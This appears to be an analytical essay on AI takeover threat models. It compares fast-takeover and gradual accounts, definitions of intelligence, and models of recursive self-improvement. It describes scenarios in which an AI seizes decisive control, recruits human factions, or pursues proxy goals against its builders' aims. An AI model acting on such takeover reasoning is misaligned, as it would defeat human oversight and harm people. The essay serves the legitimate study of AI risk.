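# Assumptions about intelligence shared by fast-takeover and gradual accounts of AI risk

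## The fast takeover scenario and the accounts that reject it

In the fast takeover scenario, a single artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself rapidly, has no rival of similar strength, and takes control of the world in a sudden, decisive move. Because its aims differ from those of the people who built it, the result is human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. This is the classic form of the argument that AI could be catastrophic, and many critics still direct their objections at it. Proponents of several other accounts reject the speed, the single system or the sudden move, but still think catastrophe is likely enough to worry about.

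The fast takeover scenario has three premises, which entered the literature at different times. The first is rapid self-improvement, in which an AI of roughly human ability quickly makes itself far more able than any person. The second is that no other AI system, company or state keeps pace, so the system has no comparable rival. The third is a decisive strike, in which the system uses its lead to take control in one move that nobody can stop or undo.

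### Good's machine and Bostrom's takeoff

The idea of rapid self-improvement came first. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave talks on artificial intelligence in 1962 and 1963, which led to his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He wrote the first draft in April 1963, according to his own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human ability far behind.

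Good opened the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", so he was not presenting the explosion as a disaster. He added a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His argument for the explosion is only about machine design. It includes no reason to think that a second machine would lag far behind the first, or that skill at designing machines would bring power over armies and governments.

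Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put the three premises together in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that also contains other scenarios. He compared people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves because humans have cleverer brains. Humans could come to depend on machines in the same way. His chapter on speed is about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarised the chapter for a reading group on the book. Bostrom modelled the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

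rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and researchers. Later the system would do more of the work itself, until it passed the crossover, his term for the point beyond which its own actions drive most of its further improvement. From there each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance meanwhile holds steady or falls, growth accelerates. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

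Grace thought the case was too qualitative to support that conclusion, and she used Google to show how far off the crossover may be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves about 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small takes a very long time to matter. She also doubted that a new human-level system would find large, easy gains, such as reading the whole internet or buying far more hardware, because its builders would probably have already made those gains on the way to human level. She was right about reading at least, since developers trained language models on much of the public web while the models were still far weaker than people at most work.

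In a later version of the scenario, *My takeaways from AI 2027*, Scott Alexander (2025) concluded from the detailed forecast AI 2027 that a transition to superintelligence could happen within a single year. Improvements in algorithms would compound without more computing hardware. In his summary, the first nation to reach superintelligence gains the decisive lead, whereas in Bostrom's best-known version the AI does.

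### What counts as a decisive advantage

Bostrom calls a lead of this kind a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it is large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination can be much harder than destruction. A system that killed most of humanity and perished in the attempt would have caused a catastrophe without holding a decisive strategic advantage.

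Readers discussing Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) tested the idea against history. One proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which their opponents had no immunity, and that large numbers of local rebels had joined them. A later commenter replied that an AI could also recruit human factions and play them against one another, so the Spaniards' use of allies does not spoil the example. The Manhattan Project was a weaker example. Grace remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same. The cases do not settle how large a technical lead has to be, partly because nobody can separate the effect of the Spaniards' technology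 from that of smallpox.

In the same discussion, one reader disputed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The reader argued that a project might not need to outproduce the world if it could steal, or take over the small part of the world that mattered most, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave such a team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with large-scale theft. He conceded to Bostrom that very fast change in capability could well give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if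 it took the world by surprise. Without such change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional among technologies.

### Accounts that drop a premise

In slow-takeoff accounts, AI systems become more capable gradually rather than in a sudden leap. In Christiano's version, many such systems take over work in policing, business and government, where they pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. In this account, people lose control either gradually or in a crisis during which many systems go wrong at once.

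Eric Drexler, an engineer, described a future of AI services, in which many task-specific AI systems together cover a wide range of work without forming a single agent. Much of the danger would then come from whoever uses them. A small group of extremists with expert help in virology could make a new pathogen, and rival states could race to build new weapons.

In multipolar accounts, several AI systems have comparable strength and there is no single strike. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagined an economy of AI-run companies that maximise output and slowly use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not. A related argument, called gradual disempowerment, is that people will lose influence as economies and states stop depending on human work.

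Some writers still expect an intelligence explosion but consider a wider range of dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, treats a takeover by AI as one danger among several, including a takeover by the people who control the AI and new weapons such as drone swarms.

### Speed, smoothness and the number of leaders

Arguments about "fast" takeoff often conflate three properties that can vary separately. Speed is how quickly takeoff happens. Continuity is whether AI improves along the path that past progress would lead an observer to expect, and a takeoff is discontinuous if AI jumps well above that path. Polarity is whether one AI system or project is far ahead of all others (unipolar) or several are of comparable strength (multipolar). CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, treats the three separately and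 notes that even a fast takeoff can be continuous.

Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, gave an example of progress that was both smooth and fast. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces pictures and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, could produce low-quality black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 their faces were nearly photorealistic. No research group leapt ahead during those four years. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power. Image generation is a single narrow skill, so the example doesn't predict how takeoff would go, but it does show that progress without jumps doesn't guarantee time to react.

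The same holds for growth that speeds up. Suppose an AI system's ability takes twelve months to double, then six, then three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The curve has no break, yet every doubling happens within two years, and the process continues until some physical limit stops it. Writers on takeoff use "hyperbolic" to mean roughly this kind of growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

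The usual terms for takeoff speed are misleading. CeSIA describes Christiano's "slow" takeoff as resembling the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the pace. Much of that range would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, where "slow" means decades or centuries. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may even bring very powerful AI sooner, because useful systems along the way can attract investment and speed up research.

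Polarity, or whether power ends up with one leader or several, is a separate question from takeoff speed. Barnett pointed to the rifle, which improved a little each decade and still gave the nations rich enough to manufacture it a large strategic advantage over those that could not. A lone leader can therefore emerge without a sudden jump in capability. A fast takeoff can also leave several powers. In another of Critch's scenarios, several AI systems become superintelligent within months, but techniques spread fast enough that no single system wins, and the systems divide the Earth among themselves. Speed does affect the odds, because a leader who improves rapidly is harder to catch, but an intelligence explosion could lift all the leading projects together.

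*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) sets out how four positions combine these properties. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the fast takeover scenario. The economist Robin Hanson debated him at length.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump in ability around human level, before any self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
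| World economy afterwards | Growth keeps accelerating, with no slower doubling on the way | Growth keeps accelerating, after complete doublings of about a year | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years or more slowly |
| Ability spread over many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are the modellers' readings of other people's published views, so they are only a rough guide. On these readings, Christiano expects an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky does, but rejects his view that there will be a single winner. Hanson rejects the explosion but still expects an economy that doubles in weeks or months.

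### The beliefs underneath

Behind all these positions lie beliefs about what intelligence is worth. Four of them recur:

- Reinvestment returns are how much further improvement in AI results when AI ability goes into improving AI.
- Task returns are how much success at a real-world task rises with the ability of whoever does it.
- Transfer is the carrying over of competence from the fields where a system gained it to others.
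- Conversion is the turning of cognitive ability into control over resources, people and events.

People can hold each belief in a weaker or a stronger version. Take the belief that a faster car gets you to work sooner. The weak version is that a car that can do 80 kilometres an hour gets you there sooner than a moped that can do 40. The strong version is that every further increase in top speed shortens the journey by just as much, however fast the car already is. On a road with traffic lights and other drivers, the weak version is true and the strong one is false. The weak version is enough to justify replacing the moped, but buying a racing car to halve a ten-minute commute depends on the strong one, which evidence about mopeds doesn't support.

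The version an argument uses affects how its premises combine. Critics of the fast takeover scenario multiply the probabilities of its three premises. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is less than 3%. Defenders reply that the premises are not independent, because one view of intelligence supports them all. Someone who holds the strong versions of all four beliefs will expect an AI to improve itself quickly, to outrun its rivals as a result, and to use its lead to gain control.

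Christiano's concession to Bostrom gives the defenders some support, since it links the decisive advantage to the speed of the change. Martin and Eth's model is structured much as the defenders describe. Several of its conclusions depend on four questions about intelligence: how hard further improvement is at around human level, whether the difficulty rises steeply after that, whether there is a ceiling close above human ability, and whether progress depends on earlier gains in intelligence or on outside processes such as physical experiments. The answers affect the model's conclusions about the explosion and the speed of takeoff, and through them whether one project wins. But Martin and Eth drew those links to map a debate, so the model shows how people reason about takeoff and isn't independent evidence that the premises go together.

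Christiano, Drexler and Critch each gave up at least one of the three premises, but they may have kept the view of intelligence that supports those premises. If they did, a good objection to that view counts against their accounts as well as the fast takeover scenario. If their accounts need only the weak versions of the four beliefs, the same objection could refute the scenario but not their accounts.

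## What "intelligence" means in these arguments

The four beliefs are all about ability or intelligence, and writers on AI risk use those words in three main ways. Some mean an individual's cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests measure. Others mean the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and some add that the system must do so efficiently. Depending on the meaning, a belief such as conversion can be true by definition or a doubtful factual claim.

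### Cognitive ability

The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as comparing weights and remembering digits, and Binet scored each child against others of the same age. Modern IQ tests also compare people of the same age, and testers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation is usually 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means that a person did better than about 98% of the population, not that they are 30% more intelligent than someone who scored 100.

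Intelligence test scores are still useful because they stay stable over time and predict how well people do at school and in other mentally demanding work. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as *g*, for general intelligence.

This scale works poorly for machines. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the population used for comparison would keep changing. A computer could also earn a respectable IQ with a set of programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, yet be next to useless at anything else. A person's high score is informative because human abilities tend to be correlated, but machine abilities may not be.

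### Achieving goals in many environments

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, animals and machines. They compared psychologists' definitions and concluded that these share the idea of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To express this mathematically, they described a loop in which an agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what earns reward depends on the environment.

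Their measure adds up the agent's success over all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
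- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
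- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth, so simple environments dominate the total. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, plays superbly in one complicated environment with a tiny weight and does badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run because it considers every possible environment and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

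Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights also depend on which basic computer, or reference machine, runs the programs, so changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher.

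The preference for simple environments is more controversial. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is strong where AI risk is concerned. Preferring simple explanations may be good advice for an agent guessing what sort of environment it is in, but it doesn't follow that simple environments matter most. Negotiating with a government, for example, happens in a very complicated environment but matters far more for a takeover than guessing coin flips does.

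### Efficient cross-domain optimization

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. Optimization power is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue has this power on a chessboard, and natural selection has it too, since it produces organisms that reproduce far better than random DNA would. The definition also requires the ability to work across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The definition requires efficiency because natural selection also works across many domains, but it is slower than a human engineer and needs far more computation for the same result.

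Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. However, efficiency matters a great deal for takeoff. An AI system that needs a data centre to match a research team has the same ability as one that needs only a laptop, but the laptop system's owners could run a million copies of it.

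Yudkowsky warned that he had devised the definition for other purposes and that it might not suit debates about an intelligence explosion. He drew a comparison with early scientists asking why fire is hot. They would have done better to point at a burning heap of sticks than to define fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off. He pointed to intelligence by calling it the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", which lets people play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity. Two people can use this description to agree on what they are discussing, but not to work out how much difference more intelligence would make. People also did everything on his list with the help of teachers, tools and earlier discoveries.

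### How much of achievement is cognitive ability

The philosopher Magnus Vinding separates individual cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive ability is clearly part of goal-achieving ability, but people disagree about how large a part. Vinding bases the broader notion on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence but also counts people's tools. In Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, the agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and money, factories and armies belong to the environment. Two companies that make decisions in the same way would therefore have the same universal intelligence, even if one had a thousand times as much money and achieved far more. By Vinding's definition, the richer company would have the greater ability to achieve goals.

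He describes two deliberately simple models at opposite ends of a spectrum. One treats human cognitive ability as the bottleneck to growth, and the other as one of many.

| | Cognitive-bottleneck model | Many-bottlenecks model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of goal-achieving ability that is individual cognitive ability | Very large | Rather modest |
| What limits economic and technological growth | Mainly human cognitive ability | Cognitive ability along with energy, manufacturing, instruments and other tools |
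| How machines overtake people in the abilities that matter most for growth | Suddenly, perhaps within months or weeks | Gradually, over decades or even centuries |
| Growth once machines overtake people | The economy doubles in months or weeks, or faster | Growth stays roughly on its existing trend |

Vinding finds the many-bottlenecks model more plausible. Human brains don't seem to have become larger or more advanced in the last 20,000 years, and some earlier groups may have had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Yet nearly all economic growth has happened in that time, which he credits to culture and tools. He also points out that computers have far outdone people at arithmetic and memory for decades, while world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

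The history of brains is good evidence that cognitive ability isn't enough for growth, but much weaker evidence about what a large increase in cognitive ability would do, because no such increase happened in those 20,000 years. The growth figures are weak evidence too, as Vinding says of each example he gives. The cognitive-bottleneck model predicts an explosion only after machines overtake people at enough of the abilities that matter, and arithmetic and memory are only two of these. If people still have to do everything else, growth can slow while computers get faster.

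Vinding also remarks that removing every combustion engine from the world of 1950 would have stopped growth. That is true, but removing every engineer would also have stopped it. Both were necessary, and the example doesn't show which was in shorter supply.

Vinding places Good and Bostrom near the cognitive-bottleneck end of the spectrum. Hanson and Drexler fall in between, because they think explosive growth is quite likely but expect it to come from a whole economy of AI systems. Neither model implies that AI is safe, and someone who accepts the many-bottlenecks model could still prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe.

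### One intelligence or many

Both models assume that cognitive ability exists and that a system can have more or less of it. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a disagreement over that assumption. Realists hold that a single process underlies intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that people can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure. They think we can understand each process only in the surroundings where it developed, and that ranking different kinds of system by intelligence is impossible or meaningless.

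Realism and pluralism about intelligence are the ends of a range. A researcher might believe that one process underlies all intelligence and still test AI systems one field at a time, because nobody has a good universal test. Realists also needn't rank every system on a single scale, since different systems may be best under different limits on time, memory or energy. When larger language models do better on many tasks at once, realists tend to see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists tend to see systems that developers have tuned to the tests people chose.

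Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists compare other properties, such as how dangerous one system is to others. This is a reasonable suggestion for AI risk, because one need not settle how intelligent a system is to ask whether it could shut down a power grid.

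### Four hard cases

A desert ant searches for food on ground with few landmarks. It finds its way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has travelled, a method biologists call path integration. No IQ test applies to the ant, and it would do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure for the same reason as Deep Blue. Pluralists object that each method is best in its own place and none is best everywhere, since path integration would work poorly in a forest, where there are landmarks to steer by and obstacles in the way. But a measure that adds up results over many environments already allows for a specialist that excels in one environment and fails in others. The objection does count against the weights given to each environment, since someone has to decide how much the desert matters compared with the forest.

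Realists answer that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only in the observer's description and that the ant just follows chemical gradients. But Oldenburg and colleagues themselves describe the ant as measuring distance and direction, which makes it look much more like a navigator than an animal following a scent.

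An octopus does much of its neural processing in its arms, which act partly on their own. A tester would have to decide whether to assess one animal or a brain and eight partly independent arms. Realists reply that a process can be spread out physically and still be a single computation. Legg and Hutter's formula can be applied to the octopus because it depends only on how the whole system behaves, but someone still has to define the whole system. Similarly, a thousand copies of an AI model working on one task could count as one very able system or as a thousand ordinary ones, and whether a takeoff looks unipolar depends partly on how we count them.

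A company has no IQ, but it can design and build an airliner, which none of its employees could do alone. Yudkowsky uses "agency" for well-coordinated groups as well as individuals, and counts firms among the rational agencies that microeconomics studies. A company therefore counts as intelligent on his definition, though it is not always efficient, since it may spend thousands of hours of its employees' time on a decision that one able person could make in an afternoon. Companies also show that something can be better than any individual human at achieving goals without containing a mind smarter than a human's.

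No single mind, however clever, could have achieved the moon landing. It took rocket factories, computers, tracking stations and a great deal of public money as well as good engineers. An AI system that reasoned better than every one of those engineers would still have needed someone or something to build the rocket. But AI doesn't have to remain a single mind. With enough computers, its owners could run as many copies as the project had engineers, and the copies could share what they learned. That would end the shortage of engineers but no other shortage. How much faster the project would go depends on whether it was limited mainly by ideas or by hardware, and Vinding's two models differ on that question.

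### Can one scale rank minds?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, as earlier technologies did, think that talk of superintelligence relies on a confused picture that ranks species on a line from least to most intelligent and puts a future AI far beyond humans. They argue that intelligence, especially in comparisons between species, "is not well defined, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale", and that power is the property that matters.

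The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, quotes the objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and answers it with a parody by Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017). The parody uses common arguments against superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning because it could refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that, since there are endlessly many measures, any machine will be larger than a human on some and smaller on others. The AI Futures Project adds other puzzles, such as whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person. People can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. In the same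 way, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

The reply works because a jumbo jet exceeds a person in length, height, weight and volume, so every sensible way of combining those measures gives the same ranking. Similarly, in Legg and Hutter's formula, if one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, its total is higher under any positive weights, so disputes over Occam's razor and reference machines don't affect the ranking.

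When two systems are each better at different tasks, which one counts as more intelligent depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose system A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.1 at navigation, and system B scores 0.5 and 0.4. If the two tasks count equally, A leads by 0.50 to 0.45. If navigation counts for three quarters of the total, B leads by 0.425 to 0.30.

So two things that differ greatly can be clearly ranked if one exceeds the other on everything that matters. The parody gives no reason to expect that a large gap in one ability will bring gaps in all the others. Garfinkel and colleagues touch on this in a footnote, acknowledging that lamp posts exceed human size in "narrow dimensions". Size is also an unusually favourable example, because geometry ties its measures together. If an engineer doubles a machine's height and keeps its shape and materials the same, its volume and weight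 increase eightfold. No comparable law ties chess to diplomacy, and Deep Blue was far better than nearly everyone at chess but had no ability in diplomacy.

A system that outdid people at every cognitive task would be more intelligent than people on any reasonable definition, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not show that superintelligence is meaningless. The objection does count against assuming that an AI system far ahead of people in programming and mathematics must be equally far ahead in politics or war.

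### Arguments that change the meaning midway

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas makes it easy to change the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through an argument. A simple version of the argument is that AI systems will become more intelligent than people, and more intelligent creatures control less intelligent ones, as people control gorillas, so AI systems will control people.

In the claim about AI, "intelligent" usually means cognitive ability, since the evidence consists of results on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. In the claim about gorillas, it means the ability to achieve goals, including everything people use to achieve them, such as the guns, fences, farms and governments with which they control gorillas. An unarmed person alone with a gorilla would control very little. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that cognitive ability leads to most of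 the other things people use to achieve their goals. This may be true, since people did invent guns by thinking, though over many generations and with the help of earlier tools. But the premise amounts to the cognitive-bottleneck model together with a strong version of conversion, and it needs separate evidence.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has a smaller gap of the same kind. He infers that a machine that surpasses any one person could design better machines than people can. But people design machines in large organisations, with laboratories, suppliers and chip factories, so a machine could surpass the best individual designer without surpassing the whole industry. Good's defenders can reply that many copies of the machine would form their own industry. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on how many copies the machine's owners can run and what equipment they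 have, rather than on how clever one machine is.

Using the goal-achieving meaning throughout doesn't remove the difficulty either. Under that meaning, a system far more intelligent than people is better than they are at gaining control over resources, because that is one of the goals it excels at. Transfer and conversion become true by definition, but it becomes doubtful that an AI system is superintelligent in this sense, and no test of mathematics or programming can establish that on its own.

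Critics of the intelligence explosion can make the same kind of mistake. Yudkowsky discusses a definition on which a system improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity increases while it is isolated from the world. Under this definition, self-improvement provably goes no faster than the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow. But an AI system could design a better chip, or write a faster version of its own program, without increasing its Kolmogorov complexity in isolation. So the proof, though sound, doesn't limit how quickly AI could improve in the ordinary sense of getting better at useful work.

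## Whether AI that improves AI leads to accelerating progress

Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write much of their code, so few people doubt that AI can help improve AI. They disagree about whether the help compounds. Each improvement could make the next one arrive sooner. But progress could slow down, even with machines doing all the work, if improvements become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. The outcome depends on the returns from reinvesting AI's gains in further AI research.

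### The multiplier

Yudkowsky introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons that emerge at once had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of growth therefore depends on how long each round of fission takes as well as on k.

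Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium, but he used k to sort three views of what AI research will do:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. Most search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work w brings a return of about log(w). An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into itself gains about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the total only to about 6.915.
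- In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. People have reinvested their discoveries for many decades, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially as a result. AI systems would join that economy gradually and raise its growth rate, with no single system contributing much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1. People could never spend the gains from farming, science or computers on bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could spend its gains on more hardware, faster processors and better algorithms, so its growth should be much steeper than human growth has been.

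### Evolution, chess and computer chips

People on both sides have cited the same historical records, which Yudkowsky says include human evolution, chess programs and Moore's law. Each record fits more than one of the three views.

Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If better brains had become exponentially harder to find, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky calls this argument a great oversimplification but thinks that a fuller analysis leads to much the same conclusion. A sceptic can answer that much of the difference between modern people and *Homo erectus* lies in language and accumulated culture, so better brains alone achieved less than the record suggests.

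Chess programs gained a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computers doubled in speed. Whether this looks like the fizzle depends on how the gains are measured. In rating points, exponential growth in computing speed produced only linear gains. But the rating scale is logarithmic. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead about a hundred, so the ratio of a program's score to a fixed opponent's grew exponentially too. Neither measure is quite the right one, because a program's chess rating doesn't show how good it is at improving programs.

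Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s, which suggests that new ideas become harder to find. But the researchers thought no faster in the 2010s than in the 1970s. If they had run on the chips they were designing, their speed would also have doubled every two years. Whether that would have outweighed the growing difficulty depends on how fast the results improved compared with how fast the research effort grew.

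### A model of research

Economists make this comparison with a simple model of research, which several writers have applied to AI:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a fixed stock of computers can do. It doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of a system, or when the system improves by an amount that helps research just as much.
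- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort pays off when many researchers work at once. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they duplicate work and get in each other's way.
- β (beta) is how much harder further improvement becomes as software gets better.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Suppose AI does all of it, on hardware that stays the same. Every doubling of A then doubles the AI workforce, so R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Writers on the subject usually state the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

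In plainer terms, the ratio is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it so far. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with one AI system that writes a paper a month. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the next 6 and the next 18. The hardware can run two systems after the first doubling and four after the second, so the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the requirement rises only from 2 papers to 3 and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Improvement gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

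To see how much r matters, let λ be 1 and let the first doubling take six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 4.8 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.4 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 weeks | 6 months | 7 years |
| Time for all ten | 26 months | 5 years | 27 years |

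Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. At r = 1.5 the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 29 months, which is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point. The differences between the same values of r shrink when researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 0.5, ten doublings take about 38 months at r = 1.5 and nearly 11 years at r = 0.7.

The belief in reinvestment returns therefore has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, AI speeds up AI research, but progress keeps its pace only while outside inputs such as chips, money and people keep growing. In the strong version, r is above 1, so if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, progress accelerates until it nears some limit.

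Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs the strong version. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that full automation of research isn't enough, because ideas can still become harder to find faster than the machines improve. The weak version can still produce a burst of progress. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think the best AI systems improve at roughly that pace today, with growing hardware, but the burst would start when AI could already do the work of AI researchers.

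### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r while people still do the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the field. For image recognition, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how much less computing a program needed each year to reach the same accuracy. It counted authors who had published on deep learning and computer vision as a stand-in for research effort. It used similar methods in other areas, and Eth and Davidson collect the results.

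| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

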